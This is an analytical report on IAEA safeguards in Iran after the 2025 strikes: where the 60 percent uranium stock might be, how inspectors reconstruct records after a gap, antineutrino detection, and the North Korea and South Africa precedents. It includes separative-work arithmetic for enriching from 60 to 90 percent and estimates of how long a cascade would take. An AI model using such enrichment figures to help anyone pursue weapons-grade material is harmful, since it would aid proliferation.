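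Satellite images are better evidence about large, slow projects. Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026) recalls that in October 2026 Grossi said there were no indications that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the facilities damaged in the strikes. Rebuilding an enrichment hall takes months of excavation and construction, which would be hard to hide at a site that so many people are watching, though this applies only to sites that people know to watch.

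### The enrichment plant nobody has inspected

On 12 June 2025, the day before the attacks, Iran wrote to the Agency that it "intends to establish a new enrichment facility" called the Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant. It gave the location as the site of its nuclear fuel company and said the design documents were ready for examination there. The Agency arranged to send inspectors the next morning but cancelled the visit when the bombing began, and Iran has never let them in.

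Seventeen months later the Agency still did not know exactly where the enrichment plant was, or whether it contained any nuclear material. It was "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), which draws on Grossi's confidential November report. Diplomats told Reuters they believed the plant was in the Isfahan tunnels, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* (2025) reached the same view, but a senior diplomat told Reuters its location was still unknown. In February 2026 Iran said that the plant, too, had come under attack. The Agency then offered to look at the design documents anywhere, including at the atomic energy organisation's offices in Tehran, where rubble and unexploded bombs would have posed no danger, but it did not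 get to see them.

The Agency never had continuity of knowledge at the new plant, whereas at Natanz and Fordow it had it and lost it. Because there is no earlier measurement of the new plant, the Agency cannot say what normal conditions there would look like.

The plant may well have been empty. "Intends to establish" suggests a project at an early stage. The rule that preceded Modified Code 3.1, which Iran went back to in practice in 2021, normally requires notice at least 180 days before a new facility receives nuclear material. If Iran was following that rule, it did not plan to bring in uranium before December 2025. It could still have installed centrifuges without bringing in uranium. If the diplomats are right about the location, a plant designed for enrichment and much of the 60 percent uranium were inside the same mountain.

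### What may have happened to the uranium

The Agency has not published how much of the 440.9 kg was at each site on 13 June. Besides the material in the Isfahan tunnels, some was presumably at Fordow and the pilot plant at Natanz, where it was made. More than one of the possibilities below may therefore be true, each for a different part of the stock.

Most of the uranium is probably where Iran left it, underground and behind damaged entrances. According to the Reuters report in Dawn, the IAEA and Western powers believe the bulk of the stock is intact, and diplomats have placed much of it in the Isfahan tunnels. This is plausible because bombing can close a tunnel much more easily than it can destroy small steel cylinders deep inside. The belief presumably also rests on intelligence that outsiders can't examine. But even if the uranium survived, intact cylinders could have been moved by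 now. The vehicles at the entrance weaken the case that the uranium is still there a little, since they leave open whether the tunnels are still shut.

Iran may have moved the uranium. On 13 June 2025 Araghchi wrote to Grossi that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". According to Rauf, Iran said it had already adopted them and would explain in due time. Grossi replied at once that Iran had to declare any transfer out of a safeguarded facility. Iran has declared none, but this is little evidence that none took place, because Iran has also sent the Agency no information about any of the bombed facilities.

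"Special measures" could mean moving the uranium by truck or sealing it in place behind locked doors and piled earth. Moving it would not have been physically hard. As solid uranium hexafluoride, 440.9 kg of uranium weighs about 650 kg and fills about 130 litres. Operators have to divide it among many small cylinders and keep them apart, because too much in one place could start a chain reaction, but a few trucks could carry it. Iran had nine days between the first Israeli attacks and the American ones, though it would have had to move the uranium during an air war and under close observation.

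Possible destinations for the uranium include two tunnel complexes. The Institute for Science and International Security says that one near Natanz, dating from 2007, may have a role in storing enriched uranium, and it wants closer scrutiny of continuing construction at a newer one at Pickaxe Mountain. These observations are not evidence that any cylinder was taken to either site.

Part of the stock may have been in pipes, centrifuges or cylinders that the bombs broke open at the pilot plant in Natanz or at Fordow. That uranium would still exist, but in a different form. Uranium hexafluoride reacts with moisture in the air to form a corrosive gas and a powdery compound of uranium, oxygen and fluorine, which settles on nearby surfaces. The powder would be hard for Iran to collect for use and for inspectors to measure.

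Public evidence doesn't allow a good estimate of how much uranium was lost in this way. The damage at both plants was severe, but together they were making only a little over 1 kg of 60 percent uranium a day, so the amount lost was probably modest unless Iran had let finished cylinders accumulate there. Even if the attacks scattered 90 percent of the stock, enough would remain for a weapon, because a significant quantity is about 42 kg, less than a tenth of the stock.

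Iran could have enriched some of the uranium further, to the roughly 90 percent that weapon designers prefer, but it could hardly have done so at its known plants. Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025) reports the Institute's conclusion that the attacks had knocked out nearly all the centrifuges at those plants, leaving "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium there. Iranian officials have also said that the country is no longer enriching uranium.

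A hidden plant is the difficulty, because it could be small. Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units, which they calculate from the amounts of product $P$, waste $T$ and feed $F$ and a function $V$ of the enrichment $x$ of each:

$$W = P\,V(x_P) + T\,V(x_T) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

To get 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90 percent enrichment, a plant has to make 27.8 kg of product. If it starts from 60 percent and leaves waste at 5 percent, it needs 42.9 kg of feed and

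$$W \approx 27.8 \times 1.76 + 15.2 \times 2.65 - 42.9 \times 0.08 \approx 86\ \text{units}$$

Making the same product from natural uranium, with waste at 0.3 percent, would take about 5,400 units. Iran had therefore done more than 98 percent of the work before the attacks. The IR-6 cascades at Fordow had up to 174 machines each. Assuming each machine does 5 units of work a year, a cascade of that size could do the remaining work in about five weeks. In practice it would take longer, because no real cascade reaches its theoretical best and this one would first have to be built. Still, 174 machines are less than 1 percent of the number Iran had installed in its declared plants, and nobody outside Iran knows how many it had elsewhere.

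Iran could also skip further enrichment, since the 60 percent uranium is already direct-use material. It would then have to turn the uranium into metal, and the attacks damaged the uranium metal area of the Isfahan conversion plant. There is no public evidence that Iran has done any of this. The lack of visible activity at known sites is some evidence that Iran is not operating a large plant, but very little evidence that it is not operating a small one.

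Iran's silence doesn't help to choose among the four. If the uranium is intact, a truthful report on its location would show the United States where to bomb. Tabnak reported that on 3 November Iran cited Trump's continuing threats against its nuclear facilities as a reason normal inspections were impossible. Kazem Gharibabadi, now a deputy foreign minister, has also said that the Agency probably wants to see the damaged sites to assess how well American weapons worked. If Iran had lost most of the stock, it might also keep quiet, since other governments would still treat it as having material for ten bombs.

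The stock could be larger than 440.9 kg if a hidden plant has been adding to it, though a decrease is much more likely. A decrease will be hard to interpret. If inspectors get in and find 400 kg, the missing 41 kg, almost exactly one significant quantity, might be a film of powder in the ruins of Natanz and Fordow, or somebody might have taken it.

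## How inspectors try to rebuild a record after a gap

To find out whether a missing 41 kg was still in the ruins or had been removed, inspectors would need an accurate recount, Iran's account of what happened to each cylinder, and some independent evidence to check that account against. Inspectors follow roughly the same order after any gap, whether it involves one broken seal or a whole country without inspections. The later steps usually take longer than the early ones and recover less information.

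### From a new declaration to a new balance

Rebuilding the record starts with written reports from the state. Rauf points out that Iran's safeguards agreement requires "special reports without delay" on any unusual incident that might have led to a loss of nuclear material. These reports have to be specific to be useful. If Iran declares 12 kg of uranium powder in a particular room, inspectors can go and look, but they can't check a statement that the attacks destroyed "some material". According to Tabnak, the Board of Governors listed in November 2025 what Grossi's own reports on Iran should cover, including the location, quantity, chemical form and enrichment of the uranium.

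The state's report has not been checked, so it restores no verified knowledge, but it commits the state to one version of events that inspectors can test. At this stage, inspectors cannot see any material the state leaves out.

Once inspectors have access, their most urgent job is to stop the gap from growing. They seal what they can, put cameras on the doors and record where everything is before anyone moves it. If the state has several stores, they need to do this at all of them on the same day, so that material can't be moved from one to another and counted twice. This gives the Agency a new starting date for its records but does not show what happened before then.

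Inspectors can count the containers and compare their identity numbers with the list from the last inspection. This is quick and shows whether any containers are missing. It may be nearly all they need to do for containers whose seals are still intact. For the rest, a matching number shows only that the container is there, so inspectors also have to weigh it and measure the enrichment of its contents.

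Those measurements restore knowledge of the present stock almost completely, but they don't show whether it is the same uranium as before the gap. A state could have replaced one batch with an equal, undeclared one. Laboratory analysis can help because uranium contains traces of uranium-234 and sometimes uranium-236, in proportions that depend on the feed and on how the plant enriched it. If the traces differ from those in samples taken before the gap, someone has changed the contents. If they match, a substitution is less likely, though an operator could nearly reproduce them by making the replacement from the same feed in the same machines.

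Inspectors can reconstruct the flows of material in and out of a plant only by auditing its operating records. A careful cheat's books also balance, so the audit is only as reliable as the records unless physical evidence can confirm them. An enrichment plant leaves such evidence in its waste, which contains all the uranium-235 that entered the plant and did not leave as product.

Environmental swipes can contradict a declaration even if the records agree with it. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory isolates uranium particles about a thousandth of a millimetre across and measures the isotopes in each one. In early 2023 the IAEA reported that it had found particles enriched to 83.7 percent at Fordow, where Iran had declared production at up to 60 percent. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations in the process. The particles alone could not show whether a few grams or several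 kilograms had reached that level, so inspectors had to examine the product itself.

Inspectors usually take swipe samples in declared facilities, at locations agreed in advance. The additional protocol also allows sampling across a wide area, but Bernstein, Bowden and colleagues (2020), in *Colloquium*, a review of neutrino detectors in nuclear security, note that the IAEA has not approved this for routine use. Swipes therefore help inspectors check a building they already suspect, but they are a poor way to find one.

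Finally, inspectors put the new figures into the material balance, starting from the last verified inventory. If the recount matches the expected inventory and the audited flows are credible, they have a new baseline and a reasonable account of the gap. If they could not audit the flows, they have only the baseline and the net change.

### A cask that nobody can see into

These methods assume that inspectors can get at the material. A drum of uranium with a broken seal may take them an hour to recheck, but a cask of spent fuel can take months. Power stations move fuel to dry casks after about ten years of cooling in a pool. *Antineutrino monitoring of spent nuclear fuel* (Brdar, Huber and Kopp, 2017) describes each cask as a shielded steel cylinder several metres tall that holds 10 to 17 tonnes of uranium. This fuel is typically about 1 percent plutonium, so a cask with 15 tonnes holds about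 150 kg of plutonium, or nearly 19 significant quantities.

Inspectors can measure the gamma rays and neutrons that come out of a closed cask, but the outer fuel absorbs most of the radiation from the middle. Akindele, Bowden and colleagues (2021), in *Nu Tools*, a study for the United States government based partly on interviews with 41 experts, conclude that these methods have little or no sensitivity to fuel missing from the centre. Brdar and colleagues add that the reasoning is circular, because inspectors need a model of how radiation gets through the cask to work out its contents from the radiation outside, and they need to know the contents to make the model.

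A measurement taken when the operator first closed the cask would help, since inspectors could compare the pattern then and now. But the comparison would still show almost nothing about the centre of the cask. Researchers have also tried muon tomography, which uses particles from cosmic rays to make something like an X-ray image of the cask, but by 2021 it had not given an acceptable solution.

The remaining option is to open the cask, which exposes workers to risk and may require moving the cask back to a pool. Even then, inspectors would regain only the indirect knowledge they had at the start. Inspectors normally don't measure plutonium in spent fuel because radiation from other substances masks its signal. Instead, they look for the blue glow that radioactive fuel produces in water, which confirms that the fuel is there and is radioactive enough, and they calculate the amount of plutonium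 from the fuel's declared history. A broken seal on a cask is therefore harder to recover from than a broken seal on a drum.

### Antineutrinos

Some physicists have proposed getting round the shielding by detecting antineutrinos, particles that pass through steel, concrete and mountains almost without interacting. Radioactive fragments from split atoms emit about six of them per fission. Occasionally one hits a hydrogen nucleus in a detector and produces two signals a fraction of a millisecond apart. Because this happens so rarely, a detector has to weigh several tonnes and run for weeks or months.

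Brdar and colleagues simulated a detector of 20 tonnes at the Surry power station in Virginia, and assumed that half the fuel had vanished from two casks of 15 tonnes each. Their formula for the number of antineutrinos from old fuel gives a feel for the difficulty. For a detector of mass $m$ tonnes at a distance of $d$ metres from $M$ tonnes of uranium, the count in $t$ years is

$$N = 5.17 \times m \times t \times M \times \left(\frac{10}{d}\right)^2$$

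With the detector 20 m from the two casks, the 15 missing tonnes would reduce a year's count by

$$5.17 \times 20 \times 1 \times 15 \times \left(\frac{10}{20}\right)^2 \approx 390$$

The running reactors a kilometre away would produce about 37,300 counts in the same detector, and that number varies by chance by about 190 from year to year. The loss would therefore be about twice the random variation. At 50 m the reduction would be only about 60 counts. The full simulation gives a better result than this rough comparison because antineutrinos from old fuel have lower energies than most of those from a running reactor, so the detector can partly separate the two. In the simulation, the detector had to stand within about 50 m of the affected casks and collect 20 to 80 tonne-years of data (one tonne-year is one tonne of detector running for a year).

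This is far from what inspectors need. The simulated theft removes around 19 significant quantities of plutonium, and a 20-tonne detector would take at least a year to detect it with 90 percent confidence. The customary timeliness goal for irradiated fuel is three months. Where background dominates, the data required grow with the inverse square of the loss, so detecting the loss of one significant quantity, which corresponds to less than a tonne of fuel, would take several hundred times as much data. The simulation also assumes that engineers have solved the problem of false signals from cosmic rays and natural radioactivity. At ground level, the large liquid detectors that existed in 2017 would have recorded between 10 and 10,000 false signals for every real one.

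Antineutrino detection is more promising for reactors because a running core emits far more antineutrinos than old fuel. Uranium-235 yields about 50 percent more detectable antineutrinos per fission than plutonium-239, and their energies are higher on average. The spectrum therefore shifts as plutonium builds up in a core, so inspectors can use a detector outside the building to estimate the plutonium inside without a record of how the reactor ran.

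Christensen, Huber and colleagues (2018), in *Antineutrino monitoring for the Iranian heavy water reactor*, worked through a hypothetical gap at the reactor that Iran was building at Arak, which could have made about 10 kg of weapons-usable plutonium a year. In their scenario, inspectors watch the reactor for nine months, by which time the core contains about 8 kg. The operator then shuts it down, inspectors lose access for a month, and when they return the reactor is running again with its core closed. They need to know whether the operator swapped the old core for a fresh one. Using a detector in a shipping container beside the building, 17.5 m from the core, they could find out with 90 percent confidence in about a week.

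| Situation | Detector | What the calculation promises | Calculated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40-megawatt heavy water reactor, running after a gap | 10–15 tonnes, 17.5 m from the core | Detects a complete core swap in about 7 days, or the removal of 1.9 kg of plutonium with about 90 days of data | Christensen and colleagues |
| The same reactor, still shut down | The same | Confirms within 30 days that the old core is still there, if measurement starts within a month of shutdown | Christensen and colleagues |
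| Dry casks at a power station | 20 tonnes, within about 50 m | Detects half the fuel missing from two casks after 20–80 tonne-years | Brdar and colleagues |
| Waste from reprocessing a whole core of North Korea's small reactor | Not fixed | Detects the waste after 1–2 tonne-years at 25 m, or 50–200 at 100 m | Bernstein and colleagues |

Bernstein and colleagues calculate that the same method would be accurate to 1.2 kg of plutonium after 90 days, well below the significant quantity of 8 kg. Their figure is for a 5-tonne detector, whereas Christensen and colleagues allow 10 to 15 tonnes for the same task because a real detector misses many of the particles that interact in it. All the figures in the table come from calculations, and nobody has tested them on a real gap.

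Physicists have detected antineutrinos from reactors many times, including with an 80 kg prototype in a road trailer, but according to Akindele and colleagues, no detector had been shown to detect them from spent fuel by the end of 2021. The experts they interviewed mostly saw no need for the technique under present IAEA safeguards, partly because of its cost and partly because existing methods work as long as continuity of knowledge is maintained. They were more interested in it for future agreements between a few countries. The IAEA does not appear to have used an antineutrino detector to recover a lost record since then.

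### North Korea and the order of the fuel rods

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in 1992. The country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium from spent fuel once, but inspectors' samples pointed to three campaigns, as Bernstein and colleagues recount.

Inspectors can date plutonium because one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, turns into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the build-up starts again from zero. After $t$ years the ratio of americium to the remaining plutonium-241 is

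$$\frac{\text{Am}}{\text{Pu}} = 2^{\,t/14.3} - 1$$

which gives about 0.05 after one year and 0.16 after three. If samples from the same plant show clearly different ratios, the plutonium in them cannot all come from one campaign. The ratio is the same for a milligram as for a kilogram, though, so the samples could not show how much plutonium North Korea had made.

The fuel in North Korea's 5-megawatt (electric) reactor at Yongbyon held better evidence. The reactor had run since 1986, and North Korea said that nearly all of the fuel was original. Outside analysts suspected that the country had replaced much of the core during a long shutdown in 1989 and extracted the plutonium. A full core corresponds to about 8 kg of plutonium, so the dispute was over roughly one bomb's worth.

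To settle it, inspectors wanted to measure how long individual rods had been irradiated. They needed to know where in the core each rod had been, because neutrons are most plentiful in the middle. If a rod at the edge received half as many neutrons as one at the centre, an original rod at the edge would have accumulated as much irradiation in eight years as a replacement at the centre in four. With the positions recorded, inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring a few hundred well-chosen rods.

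Over a few weeks in May and June 1994, North Korea unloaded the core, about 8,000 fuel rods. It refused to let inspectors select rods and set them aside, and it mixed the rods as they came out. In early June Hans Blix, then the Agency's Director General, told the UN Security Council that the Agency could no longer establish whether North Korea had diverted fuel in the past. North Korea maintained that the rods' original positions in the core could be worked out later, but the Agency did not accept this.

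The rods were all still there, and the Agency counted, sealed and watched them until North Korea expelled its inspectors at the end of 2002. The unloading destroyed only the information about where each rod had been, and no later measurement could restore it. Christensen and colleagues write that the question of North Korea's plutonium production before 1994 is still unresolved.

Waste from reprocessing might have offered another way to rebuild the record. In 1993 the Agency asked to inspect two sites where it suspected there was such waste, and North Korea refused. In theory, a detector of several tonnes placed 25 m away for months could detect the waste from its antineutrinos, but a team with that much access could probably take samples too. Antineutrino detection would be most useful where a state allows inspectors near a building but not inside it.

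### South Africa and the enrichment records

South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and its safeguards agreement came into force that September. Inspectors had a harder task there than in most new member states, because the country had been enriching uranium without full safeguards since the 1970s. The Agency had no earlier baseline for the country's pilot enrichment plant, which had made highly enriched uranium until 1990. It had to decide whether the stock South Africa declared in 1991 was all the plant had produced.

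South Africa opened its archives, and inspectors went through daily operating and accounting records covering the life of the plant. They could also question the people who had run it, and the government agreed to let them visit places it had not declared. They used the records to reconstruct how much uranium-235 had entered the plant, how much had left as product and how much should remain in the waste.

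The waste matters most in such a calculation. As an invented example, suppose a plant used 300 tonnes of natural uranium and left nearly all of that weight as waste. If the average enrichment of the waste is wrong by only 0.01 percentage points, the balance is wrong by

$$300{,}000\ \text{kg} \times 0.0001 = 30\ \text{kg of uranium-235}$$

which is more than a significant quantity. The first balance for the real plant did show an apparent discrepancy. Because South Africa still had the waste, inspectors could compare the records with a physical remnant, and more detailed analysis brought the two closer. The Agency eventually judged that the declared stock was consistent with what the plant could have produced, within the uncertainties to expect from data of that kind.

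In March 1993, more than a year into this work, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty. South Africa's 1991 declaration had not mentioned the weapons, and the safeguards agreement did not require it to, because the agreement covered the nuclear material that existed when it came into force. The declared stock already included the enriched uranium from the weapons. An inventory can therefore be correct without revealing a past weapons programme, and this one became known through a political decision. Weapons specialists then joined the Agency's team, and in September 1993 the Agency reported that it had found no indication that the inventory was incomplete or that any part of the programme survived.

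Inspectors still could not fully check South Africa's account of the weapons, because the government had destroyed many of the technical documents on them before the announcement. The material balance at the pilot plant agreed only to within its margin of error, which at a plant of that size can be as large as the amount of uranium needed for a weapon. Records from declared plants also cannot rule out an undeclared one, although South Africa's willingness to show inspectors other sites made one less likely.

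South Africa had several sets of evidence that inspectors could check against each other, and it let them follow up every mismatch. North Korea presumably had operating records too, but the best physical check on them was the arrangement of the fuel, and after June 1994 little evidence remained to check even good records against. The two governments' motives also differed. South Africa had given up its weapons and wanted others to believe it, so a complete investigation served its interests. Its case is therefore an encouraging precedent only for states in a similar position.

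### What a recount in Iran would involve

Inspectors would have an advantage in Iran that they lacked in South Africa, because they have a verified inventory from days before the attacks, down to the individual cylinders. Rauf estimates that the 60 percent uranium fits in 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 cm across. If there were exactly 16, each would hold about 27.6 kg of uranium, and any two would contain more than a significant quantity. Inspectors would therefore want to measure every one. If the cylinders were intact and accessible, this would take a few days, plus the wait for laboratory results.

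Reaching the cylinders takes the longest. In March 2026 Grossi said that about half of the uranium enriched to 60 percent was probably still in the tunnels near Isfahan, according to The National's *IAEA inspections at bombed Iranian nuclear sites key to lifting sanctions* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026) reports his estimate less precisely, as "a significant amount". Even a complete recount at Isfahan could leave inspectors looking for some 220 kg elsewhere.

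At the tunnels, crews would have to clear the entrances, check for unexploded bombs and test the air before inspectors could go in. If the entrances had stayed buried since June 2025, the rubble would have served as a crude seal, and satellite images could have shown that nobody had disturbed it. The Agency saw vehicles there in early 2026, which largely ruled that out. Inspectors would now have to compare every cylinder number with their own list, then weigh and sample the contents. They would also have to find every other exit from the complex.

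If the new enrichment plant is in the same tunnels, inspectors would also need its design documents to compare with what they find. Swipes could be especially informative there. Iran declared the plant as something it intended to establish, so particles of freshly enriched uranium on its pipework would indicate that it had already operated. Dust from stored cylinders could confuse the result, so inspectors would have to take samples from inside the equipment to rule it out.

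Fordow and Natanz pose a chemical problem, because any uranium hexafluoride that escaped there will have turned to powder:

$$\text{UF}_6 + 2\,\text{H}_2\text{O} \rightarrow \text{UO}_2\text{F}_2 + 4\,\text{HF}$$

Ten kilograms of the hexafluoride hold about 6.7 kg of uranium, while ten kilograms of the solid product, dry uranyl fluoride, hold about 7.7 kg. Inspectors therefore learn little from weighing a drum of scrapings, which will also contain concrete dust and metal, unless a laboratory determines what is in it. Uranyl fluoride also dissolves easily in water, so more than a year of weather may have washed some of it into the soil at the Natanz pilot plant, where the attacks destroyed the building above ground.

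How much this matters depends on how much uranium escaped. Suppose inspectors can estimate the spilled uranium only to within 25 percent, a plausible figure for a bombed building. If 41 kg spilled, the uncertainty is about 10 kg, which contains 6 kg of uranium-235, a quarter of a significant quantity. If half the stock spilled, the uncertainty is about 55 kg, which contains 33 kg of uranium-235, enough to conceal the loss of a weapon's worth of material. Iran could claim that a large part of the stock was destroyed, and inspectors might be unable to confirm or refute it.

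Inspectors would also need to count the centrifuges. Rauf cites the Agency's last figure of 125 operating cascades with more than 20,000 machines. Inspectors would want to match as many wrecks as possible to that number, because a machine that Iran lists as destroyed could be running somewhere else. If they failed to account for 5 percent, about 1,000 machines would be in doubt, enough for five or six cascades of the size installed at Fordow. Many rotors will have shattered, so inspectors would probably have to count casings. The count would not cover centrifuges that Iran made after 2021 and never installed in a declared plant.

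### Proposals for going back

Rauf proposes that the Agency's safeguards, security and safety teams help Iran's atomic energy organisation recover and catalogue the material. Together they would sort it by composition and enrichment and rebuild the material balance areas one by one. Iran could instead do the clearing alone and present the results, which would expose inspectors to fewer hazards and might suit Iran better.

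North Korea's fuel rods support Rauf's version. In a wrecked plant, the position of the debris is evidence. Powder beneath a broken cylinder supports the claim that the cylinder leaked there, but it is weak evidence once it is in a drum at the gate. If Iran clears the halls without inspectors, it may destroy that evidence even if it is being honest. The drawback is that the Agency would be helping to recover weapons-usable uranium for a state whose intentions it cannot vouch for, so someone would have to decide in advance what happens to the recovered material.

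Laura Rockwood, a former senior legal adviser on IAEA safeguards, told The National that she expected inspectors to start with the declared sites and look for undeclared activity at the same time. She thought the safeguards agreement alone would probably not be enough for the Agency to verify that the programme is peaceful, because there are "just too many questions", and that Iran would need to return to the additional protocol. The history of the gap supports her view, because a recount deals only with the declared uranium. The untracked yellowcake and centrifuges could be anywhere in the country, and inspectors would need access to workshops and mines to look for them.

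Rockwood also warned that Iran was likely to delay access to the bombed sites, perhaps as a bargaining tactic or to remove some of the uranium first. She spoke in June 2026, when the memorandum with Washington was still alive, and she expected Iran to demand sanctions relief before letting inspectors return. Even under those hopeful conditions, she did not think the work would be easy. Other former officials told Furlong, in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verifying Uranium Stocks Will Be A 'Heavy Slog'* (2026), that success would depend on the scale, scope and degree of access.

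Estimates of the time needed are rough. The Jerusalem Post's *How Iran nuclear inspections may change after strikes on key sites* suggests that retrieving and disposing of the 60 percent enriched uranium would take weeks if not months, with special machinery and protective suits. That seems reasonable for the cylinders at Isfahan if they are intact, but optimistic for powder in the ruins of Fordow. Reconstructing past production would take much longer. It took nearly two years in South Africa, where the government was willing and the plants were undamaged, so several years is a fair guess for Iran.

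Some European governments would want the uranium to leave Iran, perhaps for Russia to dilute it. This could save time, but only if inspectors recounted the uranium first. If Iran or anyone else diluted it before the recount, inspectors would need to know exactly how much low-grade uranium had been added to work out how much 60 percent material had gone in. Dilution would remove the danger from the material in the tank, but it could also hide the fact that some was missing.

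In his November 2026 report, Grossi reduced his initial demand, urging Iran to take "gradual measures" that could lead back to normal safeguards, The Business Times reported. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* notes that he still called it critical to resume verification "without further delay". These aims are in tension because a gradual return would probably start with the least contested sites and reach the uranium enriched to 60 percent last, leaving the most important gap open longest.

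A more useful first step might be to put cameras and seals at the tunnel entrances. From then on, inspectors would know whether anything large had left, and the period they eventually have to reconstruct would stop growing. The Agency would still not know what is inside, and Iran would not have to reveal where in the complex the cylinders are. Iran has ruled out a return to regular monitoring "under the present circumstances", though it has not ruled out all cooperation.

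## What may be concluded when verification has lapsed

Until inspectors reach the tunnels at Isfahan, governments have to decide how to treat a uranium stock that nobody has measured since June 2025. Public debate often merges three claims, each of which can be true without the others: that Iran has diverted uranium, that the Agency cannot verify that Iran has not, and that Iran has failed to give the access it owes.

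### Diversion, missing assurance and denied access

| Statement | What it describes | Evidence it needs | Iran's 60 percent stock, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | The uranium | A shortfall that measurement error and bomb damage cannot explain, or the uranium itself in an undeclared place | Nobody has published such evidence |
| Missing assurance | The Agency's knowledge | The Agency's own files on its last measurement and its access since | The Agency has established it |
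| Denied access | The state's conduct | The agreement, the requests, the replies and a judgment on any excuse | Iran has refused, but says it had good reason |

Missing assurance is the easiest conclusion to establish. If the Agency last measured a stock 17 months ago and has had no seal, camera or visit to rely on since, it cannot verify that stock, even if every cylinder is still where Iran left it.

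During the fighting of June 2025, the Agency could not verify Iran's stock of nuclear material, but Iran had not denied it anything, because the two sides had agreed to suspend inspections. Conversely, a state that turns away one inspection while the Agency's cameras keep transmitting breaks its agreement, though the Agency may still know where all the material is. If a thief defeats a seal without leaving a trace, the Agency will report that it found no diversion even though one occurred.

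A refusal can be evidence of diversion, but its strength depends on how often an innocent state would also refuse. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a state has diverted material, and that a state that had done so would refuse inspectors 95 percent of the time. In peacetime an innocent state might refuse only 5 percent of the time. After a refusal, the chance of diversion becomes

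$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.95}{0.1 \times 0.95 + 0.9 \times 0.05} \approx 68\ \text{percent}$$

If a stronger enemy has bombed the state's facilities and threatens to do so again, an innocent state might refuse 60 percent of the time, and a refusal then raises the estimated chance of diversion only to about 15 percent. Iran's argument about the military threat therefore weakens the inference from refusal to diversion, even if it fails as a legal excuse.

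Governments can still worry without proof that Iran has taken any of the uranium. By mid-November 2026 the Agency had missed about 17 of its monthly checks on the 60 percent stock. If Iran did take some, the system meant to detect it would not be working. The size of the stock adds to the worry but doesn't show what Iran has done with the uranium. Grossi has said that the stock could be enough for up to ten bombs but that this does not mean Iran has one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

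### How the wording hardened

On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked, the Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The finding concerned uranium particles at undeclared sites and Iran's failure since 2019 to explain them, not the 60 percent stock, which inspectors had visited that same week. The four Western powers recalled in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that Grossi had concluded he could not rule out that nuclear material remained outside safeguards.

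The Board's own resolutions date this finding to before the dispute over the bombed sites and attribute it to an older dispute. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead dates it to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to admit inspectors to those sites.

The Agency already could not give assurance about undeclared material in Iran, and after the strikes it could not do so for declared material either. It ordinarily states each year whether a country's declared material has stayed in peaceful use, but in its report for 2025 it could draw no conclusion about the material Iran had previously declared, including the HEU.

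The IAEA's Board cited that report in its resolution of 10 June 2026. The Board reiterated that, "consistent with Article 19" of Iran's agreement, the Agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" to nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices. It also called on Iran to supply complete information on its inventories and the design of its facilities, and to grant all the access needed to check that information.

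The Board chose that phrase because Article 19 allows it to report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the Agency cannot verify non-diversion. The drafters presumably did not require proof of diversion because a state could have a weapon by the time anyone had proof. The Board must, however, weigh the degree of assurance that safeguards have provided and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. The finding therefore means that assurance is missing, and it is a mistake to read it as a polite accusation of diversion.

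The IAEA's Statute sets a stricter rule for non-compliance. Once the Board has found it, it "shall" report the non-compliance to the Agency's members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The four Western powers relied on this duty in September 2026, in a second speech that the UK government published. They listed the occasions since June 2025 when the Board had delayed the report to give Iran more time.

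On 9 September 2026 the Board asked Grossi to send its new resolution, the resolutions of June 2025 and June 2026, and his latest report to the Security Council, according to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The referral imposes no sanctions by itself. After the Board previously referred Iran, in 2006, the Security Council ordered Iran to halt some nuclear work and later imposed sanctions. Russia and China can now veto any such step.

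Grossi's language also became stronger. In June 2026 he described the lack of access as "a matter of proliferation concern and of compliance". On 7 September he told the Board that the Agency had been "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" at Iran's declared facilities (The Jerusalem Post, *IAEA's Grossi*). In November he reported that the Agency was "not able to conclude" that Iran had not diverted any of its declared material (quoted in The Times of Israel, *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*).

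None of these statements contains new evidence that Iran diverted nuclear material. Between June 2025 and November 2026, the gap in verification grew longer and Iran refused more requests. This strengthens the case that assurance is missing and access was denied, but the case for diversion has changed much less.

### The Western and Agency case

Iran's safeguards agreement remains in force as long as Iran belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Grossi and the Western governments conclude that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. This position makes practical sense because a state that feels threatened has the strongest reason to want a bomb. If a threat were enough to stop inspections, safeguards would lapse where they matter most.

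The four powers accept that Iran faces "extenuating circumstances", but argue that its cooperation still falls far short of the legal minimum and that the Board showed patience by waiting 15 months to report it. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), they also say that no technical or nuclear safety reason prevents inspectors from visiting the damaged sites.

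### Iran's case

According to The Business Times, inspectors were in Iran's facilities almost every day before June 2025, and foreign governments then bombed facilities under inspection. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Iran's envoy in Vienna, Reza Najafi, says the country has "neither stopped nor suspended its safeguards obligations" but cannot perform them under continuing military operations and threats. *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026), a report by the Iranian state outlet Press TV, calls it "irrational" to expect normal safeguards in these conditions.

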